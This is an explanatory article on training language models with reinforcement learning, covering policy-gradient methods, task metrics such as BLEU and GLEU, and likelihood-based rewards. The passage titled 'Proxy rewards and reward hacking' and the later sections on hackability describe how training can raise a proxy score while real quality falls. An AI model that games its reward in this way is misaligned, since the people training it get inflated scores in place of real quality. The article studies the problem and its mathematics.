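# Task metrics and model likelihood as rewards for training text generators

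## How a text generator is trained on a reward

A language model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. It produces a translation, a summary or an answer by drawing one token after another from those probabilities. Reinforcement learning is one way to adjust such a model once it can already write passable text. The model writes an output, a scoring rule gives it a number called the reward, and a training program changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its probabilities, so that outputs with high rewards become more probable. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt.

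Ideally a person would judge every output, but training produces too many. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a model to solve mathematics problems, describes a run that took questions from a pool of about 144,000 and generated 64 outputs for each. Developers therefore use a substitute for human judgment. It can be a task metric, which is a fixed, handwritten rule. For example, BLEU and ROUGE count the word sequences that an output shares with a known good answer, and a correctness check compares the final answer of a calculation with the right one. The substitute can also be the probability that a trained language model assigns to a text. Many chat assistants learn from a third kind, a reward model, which developers train on human preferences between responses.

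### Next-token training and two complaints about it

Before any reward comes in, the model learns by imitation. The training program takes a reference, that is, a known good output, and looks up at each position the probability that the model gives to the token that really comes next. The probability of the whole text is the product of these token probabilities. Training minimises the negative logarithm of that product:

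loss = −[log p(w₁) + log p(w₂ | w₁) + log p(w₃ | w₁, w₂) + …]

In supervised fine-tuning, developers apply the cross-entropy loss to an already trained model, using prompts paired with reference answers.

Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, raised two complaints against this kind of training. One is that the model learns to predict each word only from the correct preceding words in the reference, but in use it has to continue its own words, some of them wrong. Errors then accumulate because the model was never trained in that situation. They called this mismatch exposure bias. An earlier remedy fed the model some of its own words during training but kept the reference as the target, so the target could stop fitting what the model had written. In their example, if the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has written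 "I took a walk", the next target is the fifth word of the reference, which is a second "walk".

The other complaint is that the loss differs from the score researchers use to judge the finished system. They compute the loss word by word, but BLEU on a whole output. BLEU cannot replace the loss in ordinary training, which needs a quantity that changes smoothly with the parameters, because a count of matching words changes in jumps. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) added in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* that the model is never exposed to incorrect outputs during training, so the loss does not train it to rank a nearly correct output above nonsense.

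Reinforcement learning addresses both complaints, because the policy trains on text it wrote itself and the reward can be any numerical score, even one that is not differentiable. But with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and sentences of 10 to 30 words, the search space is so large that a policy starting from random has practically no chance of producing anything that earns a reward. Ranzato and colleagues could not get plain reinforcement learning to converge from such a start, so their algorithm, MIXER, began with next-token training and introduced the reward gradually. Training still follows this order. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues that these methods got their old reputation for instability from weak starting points, and that a large pre-trained model concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, which makes even the simplest update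 workable.

### The update, in one worked step

Write π(y | x) for the probability that the policy gives to output y after prompt x, and r(y) for the reward. Training tries to raise the expected reward, the average over everything the policy might write:

J = Σ π(y | x) · r(y), summed over all outputs y

Nobody can carry out that sum, because there are far too many outputs. But its gradient, the direction in which to move the parameters so that J rises fastest, has a convenient form. Since the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π,

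∇J = Σ π(y | x) · r(y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

and this is again an average over the policy's own outputs, which a handful of samples can estimate. The resulting method is REINFORCE, which dates from 1992. The program samples an output, finds the change in parameters that would make this output more probable, multiplies the change by the reward, and applies it. The reward enters only as a multiplier, so the program never has to differentiate BLEU or look inside a correctness check.

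Plain REINFORCE is noisy. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, each update pushes up the probability of the sampled output, even a bad one, and better outputs gain on worse ones only over many samples. Subtracting a baseline b from the reward reduces this noise. The gradient ∇ log π is then multiplied by r(y) − b, so outputs that score above the baseline become more probable and those below it less probable. The subtraction does not bias the result as long as b does not depend on the sampled output. The probabilities of all outputs add up to 1, so the average of ∇ log π is zero, and multiplying it by b still gives zero.

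Ranzato and colleagues obtained the baseline by fitting a small regression that predicted the reward from the network's internal state. Wu and colleagues instead averaged the rewards of 15 outputs for the same source sentence. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm for training on human preferences, predicts the reward with a separate neural network, the critic, which adds to the memory needed for training. Ahmadian and colleagues point out that PPO typically keeps up to four models in memory: the policy, a frozen copy of the starting model, the critic and the reward model.

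Two popular methods drop the critic and go back to averaging the rewards of a group of outputs for one prompt. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) subtracts the average reward of the other outputs in the group from each output's reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, subtracts the average of the whole group and then divides the result by the group's standard deviation σ, a measure of how widely the rewards spread.

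Suppose the policy answers a mathematics question four times, and one answer is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and the group average is 0.25. For the right answer, the other three average 0; for each wrong answer, the other three average 1/3. The standard deviation is 0.43. These are the numbers by which each method multiplies the push on an output:

| Method | Right answer | Each wrong answer |
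|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, no baseline | 1 | 0 |
| RLOO | 1 | −0.33 |
| Group average subtracted, no division | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| GRPO | 1.73 | −0.58 |

The three wrong answers affect the update only when there is a baseline, in which case the update makes them less likely. The values in the row below RLOO are 3/4 of the RLOO values. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that, for any group of size G, subtracting the group average gives the RLOO value times (G − 1)/G. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that leaving an output's own reward out of its baseline keeps the estimate unbiased. Including that reward shrinks every step by the same proportion, which a slightly larger step size corrects.

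Dividing by the standard deviation σ of a group's rewards changes what training maximises. For right-or-wrong rewards, with k right answers out of G, σ is √(k(G − k))/G. Bay and Yearick show that the GRPO update for one prompt equals σ times the difference between the average direction that favours the right answers and the average direction that favours the wrong ones. If all the answers agree, σ is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. In very large groups, the division multiplies the weight of a question by 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the policy's chance of solving it. That factor is 2 for a question the policy solves half the time and about 4.6 for one it solves one time in twenty, so GRPO shifts weight toward very hard and very easy questions. The variant Dr. GRPO leaves out the division for this reason.

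The textbook locates the practical difference between RLOO and GRPO elsewhere, in clipping and in the handling of a penalty. Clipping, which GRPO takes over from PPO, limits how far one update can move a token's probability. It may matter less than its prominence suggests: in the preference-training runs of Ahmadian and colleagues it came into play less than 5% of the time, and removing it did little to the learning curves. The penalty keeps the policy near the model from which it started. KL divergence is a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and in the usual arrangement the training program replaces the reward r(y) by

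r(y) − β · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where π₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength. Ahmadian and colleagues call the penalty crucial when the score comes from a reward model, because without it the policy's text loses coherence. With correctness checks many developers now switch it off, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

### BLEU, ROUGE and GLEU

BLEU comes from machine translation. It counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens, usually for n from 1 to 4. The precision pₙ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference, with a cap: an n-gram earns credit at most as many times as the reference contains it, so that "the the the the" cannot score full marks by repeating a common word. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, who use the metric as a reward for present-day chat models, give the formula as

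BLEU = BP · exp(w₁ log p₁ + w₂ log p₂ + w₃ log p₃ + w₄ log p₄)

With the usual equal weights of 1/4, the exponential is the geometric mean of the four precisions. The brevity penalty, BP, equals 1 when the output is longer than the reference and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the output. An output half as long as its reference therefore keeps 37% of its score. Without this penalty, precision would favour very short outputs, since two safe words can both be correct.

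ROUGE, which researchers use mostly for summaries, measures recall, or how much of the reference reappears in the output. ROUGE-2 is the share of the reference's 2-grams that the output contains. ROUGE-L, a common variant, uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

BLEU was designed to score a whole collection of translations, and it works badly on single sentences. It uses a geometric mean, which is zero if any factor is zero, so an output with no matching 4-gram scores zero however good the rest is. Chang and colleagues smooth the counts to avoid such zeros. Wu and colleagues needed a reward for each sentence and devised a different score, GLEU, which pools all n-grams from n = 1 to 4 and takes the smaller of precision and recall. Precision is the number of matches divided by the number of n-grams in the output, and recall is the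 number of matches divided by the number of n-grams in the reference. The output "the cat" has perfect precision against a longer sentence that begins with those words, but its GLEU is low because its recall is low. Padding an output with extra words lowers its precision.

Take "the cat is on the mat" as the reference. It has six words and therefore 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 = 18 n-grams. Here are two possible outputs:

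| | "the cat sat on the mat" | "the cat is not on the mat" |
|---|---|---|
| Matching n-grams, n = 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 + 3 + 1 + 0 = 9 | 6 + 4 + 2 + 0 = 12 |
| Precision | 9/18 = 0.50 | 12/22 = 0.55 |
| Recall | 9/18 = 0.50 | 12/18 = 0.67 |
| GLEU | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| ROUGE-2 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 4/5 = 0.80 |

The sentence on the left changes a verb but still says the cat is on the mat. The sentence on the right reverses the meaning but scores higher on both metrics. Both sentences score zero on unsmoothed BLEU, because neither contains a 4-gram of the reference. The problem is inherent in counting matches, because "not" is only one of the output's seven words and lowers the score no more than any other extra word would.

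Correctness checks avoid this sort of error by scoring only what can be verified. The checker compares final answers for mathematics and runs tests for code, and the reward is usually 1 or 0. Everything else about the output goes unscored, so a solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning earns the same 1 as a sound one. These checks also don't suit most kinds of writing, which have no final answer to compare.

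### Four ways to turn likelihood into a reward

The likelihood of a text is the probability that a language model gives it. If a model assigns the three tokens of a text the probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the likelihood is their product, 0.09. These products are extremely small for texts of ordinary length, so researchers use the log-likelihood, which is the sum of the logarithms of the token probabilities (−2.41 in this example). It is never above zero, and values closer to zero mean more probable text. Each additional token adds a negative number or, at best, zero, so the raw sum tends to favour short texts. Wu and colleagues encountered this effect when their system searched for its most probable translation, and they corrected for length. A reward built on log-likelihood also tends to favour short texts unless the developer divides by the number of tokens or compensates in some other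 way.

"Likelihood as a reward" can mean four rather different things, depending on which model supplies the probability and which text receives it.

A fixed pre-trained model can score the policy's output. The reward is then high for text that resembles the scoring model's training data, which usually means fluent and conventional text. If the scoring model receives the output without the prompt, it cannot distinguish a faithful translation from an equally fluent sentence about something else.

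A stronger teacher model can score the output instead. The formula is the same, but the teacher is given the prompt and is good at the task, so its probabilities reflect what a competent answer looks like. The main use is on-policy distillation, in which a student model trains on its own outputs with the teacher's token probabilities as the reward.

The reward can also be the likelihood of a reference answer, which is known to be correct. The policy reads a question and writes out some reasoning, and a model (often the policy itself) then computes the probability of the reference answer given the question and that reasoning. Suppose this probability is 0.3 after one line of reasoning and 0.8 after another. The log-likelihoods are −1.20 and −0.22, so the second line of reasoning gets a higher reward, even if the policy has not yet stated the answer in either case. This reward is similar to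 a correctness check, but it is graded instead of just right or wrong. It can also be used when a correct answer can be worded in many ways and an exact comparison would fail.

Finally, the reward can be the log-probability the policy assigns to its own output, log π(y | x), which the training program already computes. This reward uses no reference or other model, so training can only make probable outputs more probable. That helps if the policy's most probable answers tend to be its best ones and does harm otherwise.

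Many training runs that nominally use another reward also reward likelihood. The KL penalty in the formula above contains the term β · log π₀(y | x), which is β times the log-likelihood of the output under a fixed model. A run that maximises GLEU with this penalty is therefore maximising a mixture of GLEU and output likelihood, along with a term that discourages the policy from concentrating its probability. The result may not be due to either score alone.

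### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

All of these scores are proxy rewards, which are numbers that training uses in place of the quality people want. A proxy may be a very good guide to quality on texts that existed before training, but training changes the texts. It pushes the generator toward the outputs that score highest, including any that score well for reasons unrelated to quality, like the sentence about the cat that is not on the mat.

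Reward hacking occurs when training raises the proxy reward while real quality stalls or falls. It requires no intent to exploit the proxy. If the policy sometimes produces an output that the proxy overrates, the update makes that output more probable, so the policy produces it more often and later updates reinforce it. The reward curve cannot reveal the problem because the reward rises in both good and hacked runs. Detecting it requires a separate measure of quality, either human ratings or a score that was not used in training.

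*Reinforcement Learning for Generative AI*, a survey by Franceschelli and Musolesi (2023), lists Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, among the limitations of rewards such as test-time metrics. It places the log-likelihood of target texts in a separate class, rewards for imitating a body of examples, and does not mention the law there. Yet the law seems to apply to likelihood too, because likelihood is also a number that stands in for quality, and an optimiser can maximise it just as hard.

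### What each reward requires

The scores also differ in what a developer must supply before training and in how finely they assign credit within an output.

| Reward | References | Extra model to run | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, ROUGE, GLEU | At least one text per prompt | None | One number per text |
| Correctness check | A right answer or a set of tests | None | One number per text, usually 0 or 1 |
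| Output likelihood, fixed pre-trained model | None | The scoring model | One number per token |
| Output likelihood, teacher | None | The teacher, often larger than the policy | One number per token |
| Reference likelihood | One answer per prompt | None if the policy does the scoring | One number for the whole reasoning |
| The policy's own likelihood | None | None | One number per token |

Task metrics are fast to compute. Chang and colleagues report that BLEU can score outputs up to 48 times faster than a reward model with 8 billion parameters. But task metrics need reference answers, which take work to produce. In the pool of 50,000 prompts from which Chang and colleagues drew their training data, people wrote 45.2% of the reference answers and language models wrote the rest, so a supposedly model-free reward may well depend on a strong model's output. A likelihood reward shifts the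 work to the training run, where another model must read every output, but that model doesn't have to generate text and can process all the tokens at once.

Scoring each token separately could improve training considerably. When the score covers only the whole text, basic GRPO assigns the same value to every token, so training reinforces a useless detour in a correct solution as much as the decisive step. *DeepSeekMath* also tried a reward model that scored each step of the reasoning, and this did better than one score at the end. A teacher's likelihood provides a score for each token. Reference likelihood is also a sum over tokens, but those tokens belong to the reference answer, so the policy's reasoning receives only the total.

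Right-or-wrong rewards can also require many samples. If a policy solves a problem one time in twenty, 66% of groups of eight answers will be all right or all wrong, nearly always all wrong, and so yield no update. Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be wasted this way on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates. Getting 95% of the update that a very large group would give takes 11 answers for a problem the policy solves half the time and 69 for one it solves one time in twenty.

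With graded scores, a group rarely lacks a training signal, because two different outputs rarely tie on GLEU or log-likelihood. However, GRPO divides by σ, which enlarges small gaps between scores as well as shrinking large ones. In a group of just the two cat sentences, each GLEU score is 0.023 from the average and σ is also 0.023, so the sentence that reverses the meaning gets a weight of +1 and the other gets −1. A right and a wrong answer to a mathematics problem would get the same weights in a group of two.

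## What each reward asks for in theory

Every reward has a best policy, the one that perfect training would produce. A flaw in that policy comes from the reward, not from noisy gradients or too few samples, so better training moves the model toward the flaw. The calculations below are for a single prompt, so the notation omits x. They also assume that the policy can be any probability distribution over outputs, although a real network can represent only some of them.

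### The best policy for a score on its own

The expected reward J = Σ π(y) · r(y) is an average of the scores of individual outputs, so it cannot exceed the highest individual score. With a task metric as the only reward, the best policy therefore puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, or on several outputs that tie for the highest score. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They distinguish it from reward hacking because it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and the policy tried every possible text. They concede that someone who wants a translation may care only about the best one, but a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is.

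The same argument holds when r(y) = log p(y), the log-likelihood of the output under a fixed scoring model. The best policy always outputs that model's mode, its single most probable text, which can be odd. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, because changing any head to a tail multiplies the probability by 2/3. But a typical sequence has about 60 heads, and the chance of getting 100 is negligible. A language model's mode may be just as unlike the texts it usually produces, so a policy that maximises likelihood need not resemble the scoring model.

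The mode, or most likely response, is not necessarily a good one. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) study likelihood as a reward with the starting model as the scorer, and call the process sharpening. They explicitly assume that the most likely response contains useful knowledge that ordinary sampling seldom brings out. Computing the likelihood of a given response is easy, but finding the most likely one is NP-hard in the worst case, so no efficient general method is known. Training on the likelihood does this difficult search once, in advance.

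The objective is even weaker if the scorer is the policy itself and changes as the policy trains. The average of log π(y) over the policy's own outputs is then minus its entropy, which reaches its maximum of zero for any policy that always writes the same text, whatever that text is. Only the starting point and randomness in sampling favour a good text over a bad one.

### Entropy turns likelihood into a prior

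The entropy H(π) = −Σ π(y) · log π(y) measures how spread out the policy is. Adding it to the expected log-likelihood gives

Σ π(y) · log p(y) + H(π) = −Σ π(y) · log[π(y) / p(y)] = −KL(π ‖ p)

which is minus the reverse KL divergence, the divergence from the policy to the scoring model. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is now p itself. The change to the reward looks small, since each output merely loses its own log-probability under the policy, but it separates a policy that repeats one text from a policy that writes just as the scoring model does. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, apply this identity token by token to on-policy distillation.

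A metric can now join the objective. Give the likelihood and the entropy a common weight β, and the result is the familiar reward with a KL penalty, where p is usually the starting model:

J = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ p)

The best policy is

π\*(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, have a short proof. Solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β · log[π\*(y)/p(y)] + β · log Z, and put this into J. The terms in p cancel, leaving

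J = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The policy affects only the last term, and J is largest when that term is zero, which happens when π equals π\*. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier and describes the optimum as the base policy exponentially tilted by the reward.

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule. The language model supplies the prior, which is how plausible each text is before scoring; exp(r(y)/β) acts as the evidence; and π\* is the posterior. For rewards that never exceed zero, Korbak, Perez and Buckley treat this as actual Bayesian inference. For example, if r(y) is the log probability that a text is inoffensive and β is 1, then π\* is the distribution of the starting model's texts, given that they are inoffensive.

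Both objectives with an entropy term therefore use likelihood as a prior and not as a goal. The odds between any two texts show this most directly:

π\*(a) / π\*(b) = [p(a) / p(b)] · exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

If two texts have the same score, their relative odds stay the same as in the starting model, so the more probable text gains no further advantage. This no longer holds without the entropy term, since a task reward plus log-likelihood alone yields a deterministic policy, as Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017) point out in *Sequence Tutor*, an early use of the KL objective. More probable texts also gain an advantage when the reward is itself the log-likelihood. The formula then gives π\* ∝ p^(1 + 1/β), which, as Huang and colleagues observe, concentrates on the mode as β goes to zero.

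*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalised optimum gives some probability to every output that the starting model can produce, and concludes that collapse is impossible. This guarantee is fairly weak in practice. With β = 0.05, a gap of 0.7 between the scores of two outputs multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring one by exp(14), about 1.2 million, so the model will almost never produce the lower-scoring one.

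### An example with four outputs

Suppose a model can answer a prompt in only four ways. The numbers are invented.

| Output | Model's probability p | Metric | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a bland reply | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| B, a good answer in its own words | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| C, a mediocre answer full of the reference's phrases | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| D, nonsense | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

For β = 0.5, the formula gives B a weight of 0.3 · exp(0.6/0.5) = 0.996. The weights of A, C and D are 0.489, 0.991 and 0.1, so Z is 2.575 and B ends up with a probability of 0.39. The best policies under the different objectives are as follows:

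| Objective | A | B | C | D | Expected metric | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Likelihood plus entropy (copies p) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Metric with KL penalty, β = 1 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Metric with KL penalty, β = 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Metric with KL penalty, β = 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
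| Metric with KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Metric alone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The expected metric rises throughout the penalised rows, while quality rises and then falls. Quality peaks in the middle here because the two scores are wrong about different outputs. The model's likelihood is too high for A, which scores almost nothing on the metric, and the metric is too high for C, which is only half as likely as A under the model. The formula multiplies the two, so an output needs a decent value on both to score well.

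As 1/β rises, expected quality changes at a rate equal to the covariance between metric and quality under the current policy, so lowering β raises expected quality only while that covariance is positive. It starts at 0.079, when lowering β mainly moves probability away from A and D. It turns negative near β = 0.23, because by then nearly all the probability is on B and C, and the metric ranks those two in the wrong order. Even at the best β, expected quality is well below the 0.9 that a policy would earn by always writing B, and no value of β gives B a probability above about 39%.

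Dropping the entropy term helps for some values of β. When β is between about 0.49 and 1.74, B has the highest r(y) + β · log p(y), so a deterministic policy that maximizes this mixture always writes B and scores 0.9. The policy always writes C when β is lower and A when it is higher. A developer who doesn't know the true quality of the outputs can't tell which values of β help.

With small changes to the example, a moderate penalty is no longer clearly the best choice. If B and C swap metric scores, the text with the highest metric score is also the best text, so the penalty only lowers expected quality, from 0.90 with the metric alone to 0.80 at β = 0.2. If the starting model never writes B, with probabilities of 0.5, 0, 0.4 and 0.1 for A to D, the formula multiplies B's score by zero and no β can bring it back. Expected quality is then 0.50 with the metric alone, slightly more than the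 0.49 at β = 0.2. If the metric mistakenly gives D, the nonsense text, a score of 1, expected quality at β = 0.5 is 0.46, barely above the untrained model's 0.45. It falls to 0.34 at β = 0.2, which was nearly ideal in the table, and to zero with the metric alone.

Research on actual training is consistent with this account. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) concludes from a theoretical analysis that the penalty preserves diversity and helps generalisation if the base model is capable, but may hinder learning if it is weak. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compares the penalty with a method that rehearses correct solutions found earlier in training, using a model with 0.5 billion parameters. On the PantryPlan task, with β = 0.3, the penalised policy found a correct solution within eight attempts 82.5% of the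 time, against 79.7% for rehearsal. On the MathIR task, with the same β, the penalised policy succeeded 20.7% of the time, against 81.6% for rehearsal. The theory does not give the right β in advance, and Korbak, Perez and Buckley admit that their Bayesian view offers limited guidance on such settings.

### The likelihood of a reference answer

Let the reward be π(a | z), the probability of the reference answer a after the policy's reasoning z. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, show how close this is to a correctness check. An exact-match check lets the policy sample an answer y after the reasoning and gives 1 if y = a and 0 otherwise. For a given z, the expected reward is

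Σ π(y | z) · 1[y = a] = π(a | z)

because every term except y = a is zero. Averaged over all reasoning, the two rewards are therefore the same objective, and they have the same best policy.

The exact-match and probability rewards differ in noise. Suppose the reference answer has a probability of 0.3 after half of the policy's reasoning attempts and 0.8 after the other half. Both rewards average 0.55, but the exact-match reward has a variance of 0.25 and the probability reward 0.06, because the probability reward doesn't depend on which final answer is sampled. Zhou and colleagues prove that the gradient estimate from the probability reward likewise never has the higher variance. The reasoning is known as Rao-Blackwellisation, which replaces a random quantity with its average given what is already fixed.

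The equality holds only if exactly one string is correct. If the reference is 8/5 and the policy would write 1.6, a good checker accepts the answer, but the probability reward is low. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic checking, describes this as a trade-off in which the method avoids the false positives of model-based checkers but has the false negatives of exact match.

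Many methods use log π(a | z) instead. For one prompt and an unrestricted choice of reasoning, this does not change the optimum, because the logarithm is an increasing function and the reasoning with the highest probability also has the highest log-probability. But it does change the training signal. For a probability s, the gradient of log s is 1/s times the gradient of s, so the logarithm enlarges the gradient most when probabilities are tiny. Suppose each token of a 200-token reference answer has a probability of 0.5 after one line of reasoning and 0.6 after another. The probability of the whole answer rises from about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ to 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, and both values are effectively zero as rewards. The log-likelihood rises from −139 to −102, a difference large enough to train on. For this reason, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General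 LLM Reasoning* that the two rewards should agree on short answers and differ on long ones, and their experiments supported this.

The logarithm also makes the reward penalise risk. For example, a cautious style of reasoning might always give the reference answer a probability of 0.3, while a bold style gives it 0.9 half of the time and 0.01 the other half. The probability reward ranks the bold style higher because it is right more often, 45.5% of the time against 30%. The log reward ranks the cautious style higher, even though it is right less often, because its average log-probability is −1.20, against −2.36 for the bold style.

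Because the policy does the scoring, the gradient has a second part that trains it to state the reference answer after its reasoning. The probability reward weights this part by π(a | z), which is small after bad reasoning, while the log reward always gives it a weight of 1. Zhou and colleagues give the example of reasoning that arrives at 7 apples when the right answer is 6. The log reward still pushes the model to write 6, and they suspect that this teaches it to give answers that don't follow from its reasoning.

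A correctness check can take a logarithm as well. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes to maximise log s, where s is the policy's chance of solving a problem, and expands it as

log s = −[(1 − s) + (1 − s)²/2 + (1 − s)³/3 + …]

The first term alone is s − 1, which is ordinary expected reward minus a constant. The later terms involve the chance that two, three or more attempts all fail, and they matter most for hard problems. To include them, the method divides the summed update by the number of correct attempts instead of the number of all attempts. With N attempts, this matches the first N terms on average. For a problem that the policy solves one time in twenty, the full logarithm multiplies the weight by 20. Eight attempts multiply it by 6.7, compared with 4.6 for GRPO in large groups. The logarithm is applied after averaging over the reasoning, so the bold style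 again scores higher.

### What it means for a reward to be hackable

The four-output example shows a metric and true quality pulling apart. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when this is impossible. They call two rewards hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

so that moving from π to π′ raises one expected reward and lowers the other. Ties do not count. If the set contains no such pair of policies, the rewards are unhackable.

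Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, since it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either always or never cleans a given room. If the robot can act randomly, this proxy is hackable too. Cleaning only the attic half of the time earns 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward, while always cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward.

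A text generator is a stochastic policy. Skalse and colleagues prove that if two rewards are unhackable on the set of all stochastic policies, then either one of them is constant or they rank every policy identically. This is because expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities. Suppose three texts have true qualities of 0, 0.5 and 1, and a proxy scores them 0, 0.6 and 1. The proxy ranks the texts correctly and is off by only 0.1 on one of them. But a policy that writes the best text 55% of the time and the worst text otherwise has a higher expected quality than one that always writes the middle text (0.55 against 0.5), and a lower expected proxy score (0.55 against 0.6).

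The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that already do well on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, because it covers any set with some volume in the space of policies. This includes the set of policies within a given KL divergence of the starting model, so a KL penalty cannot make a proxy unhackable. But for a finite set of policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists.

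Neither BLEU nor log-likelihood ranks every distribution over texts exactly as quality does, so both are hackable, and the theorem gives no reason to choose one over the other. The definition of hackability is also very strict, because it counts policies that training would hardly ever find. In the authors' words, "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking".

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the condition clearly too restrictive and proposes another. The proxy must first correlate with true reward under a reference policy, such as the starting model, so that optimising the proxy is reasonable. Hacking occurs if the proxy's best policy earns less true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and notes that the definition also sets a threshold for how bad the outcome must be.

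In the example with four outputs, the metric has a correlation of 0.78 with quality under the starting model. Maximising it raises quality from 0.45 to 0.50, so by this definition it is not hackable. Log-likelihood has a weak positive correlation of 0.12, but maximising it lowers quality to 0.20, so it is hackable. The faulty metric that gives nonsense a score of 1 has a correlation of 0.31, but the policy that maximises it is worthless. A positive correlation before training is therefore not enough to predict whether maximising a reward will raise or lower quality.

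### A step toward a better teacher

With a teacher's likelihood plus entropy as the reward, the optimum is the teacher itself. If the teacher is better than the student, it seems that every step in its direction should help. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, disprove this with three possible outputs:

| Output | Reward | Student | Teacher | log(student/teacher) | Change per unit of step size |
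|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | −1.79 | +0.13 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | +2.20 | −0.64 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.50 | 0.65 | −0.26 | +0.52 |

The student's expected reward is 0.275 and the teacher's is 0.325. The step is a natural gradient step, an idealised update that measures distance between distributions rather than parameters. It changes each probability by −η · π(y) · [log(π(y)/π_T(y)) − KL], where η is the step size and π_T is the teacher. KL is the average of the log-ratios under the student, which is 0.77 here. The student writes the mediocre output nine times as often as the teacher, so the step takes probability away from it. Most of that probability goes to the bad output, because the change is proportional to how often the student writes each text, and the student writes the bad output ten times as often as the excellent one. Expected reward falls by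 about 0.19 per unit of η, so with η = 0.1 it drops from 0.275 to about 0.256.

The general condition is again a covariance. Agrawal and colleagues prove that a small step improves the student only if the outputs it overproduces relative to the teacher tend to have low reward. The teacher's higher average reward does not ensure this. In the example the loss is temporary. With repeated small steps against a fixed teacher, expected reward falls to about 0.23 and then rises to the teacher's 0.325. Reward may never recover if the run stops early or the student is too small to match its teacher. Reversing the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence avoids the loss in this example. Each step then moves every probability the same fraction of the way to the teacher's value, so reward rises from the start.

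All these results assume that the true quality of every output is known. Nobody has those numbers for real texts, especially texts that a policy will write only after thousands of updates. According to *Correlated Proxies*, in many realistic cases of reward hacking the proxy differs from the true reward by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. Cui and colleagues found a case of this in which a teacher model gave high scores to overlong, repetitive student outputs, although it rarely writes such text itself. The formula for the optimum did not reveal the problem. They found it by ranking the student's outputs by the teacher's scores and reading the highest-ranked ones.

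## How well the scores track quality before any training

Human ratings are the closest available stand-in for true quality. Researchers collect existing texts, ask people to rate them, and check how well a score agrees with the ratings. These tests need no training run, so they are far more common than training experiments.

### BLEU against learned metrics and model judges

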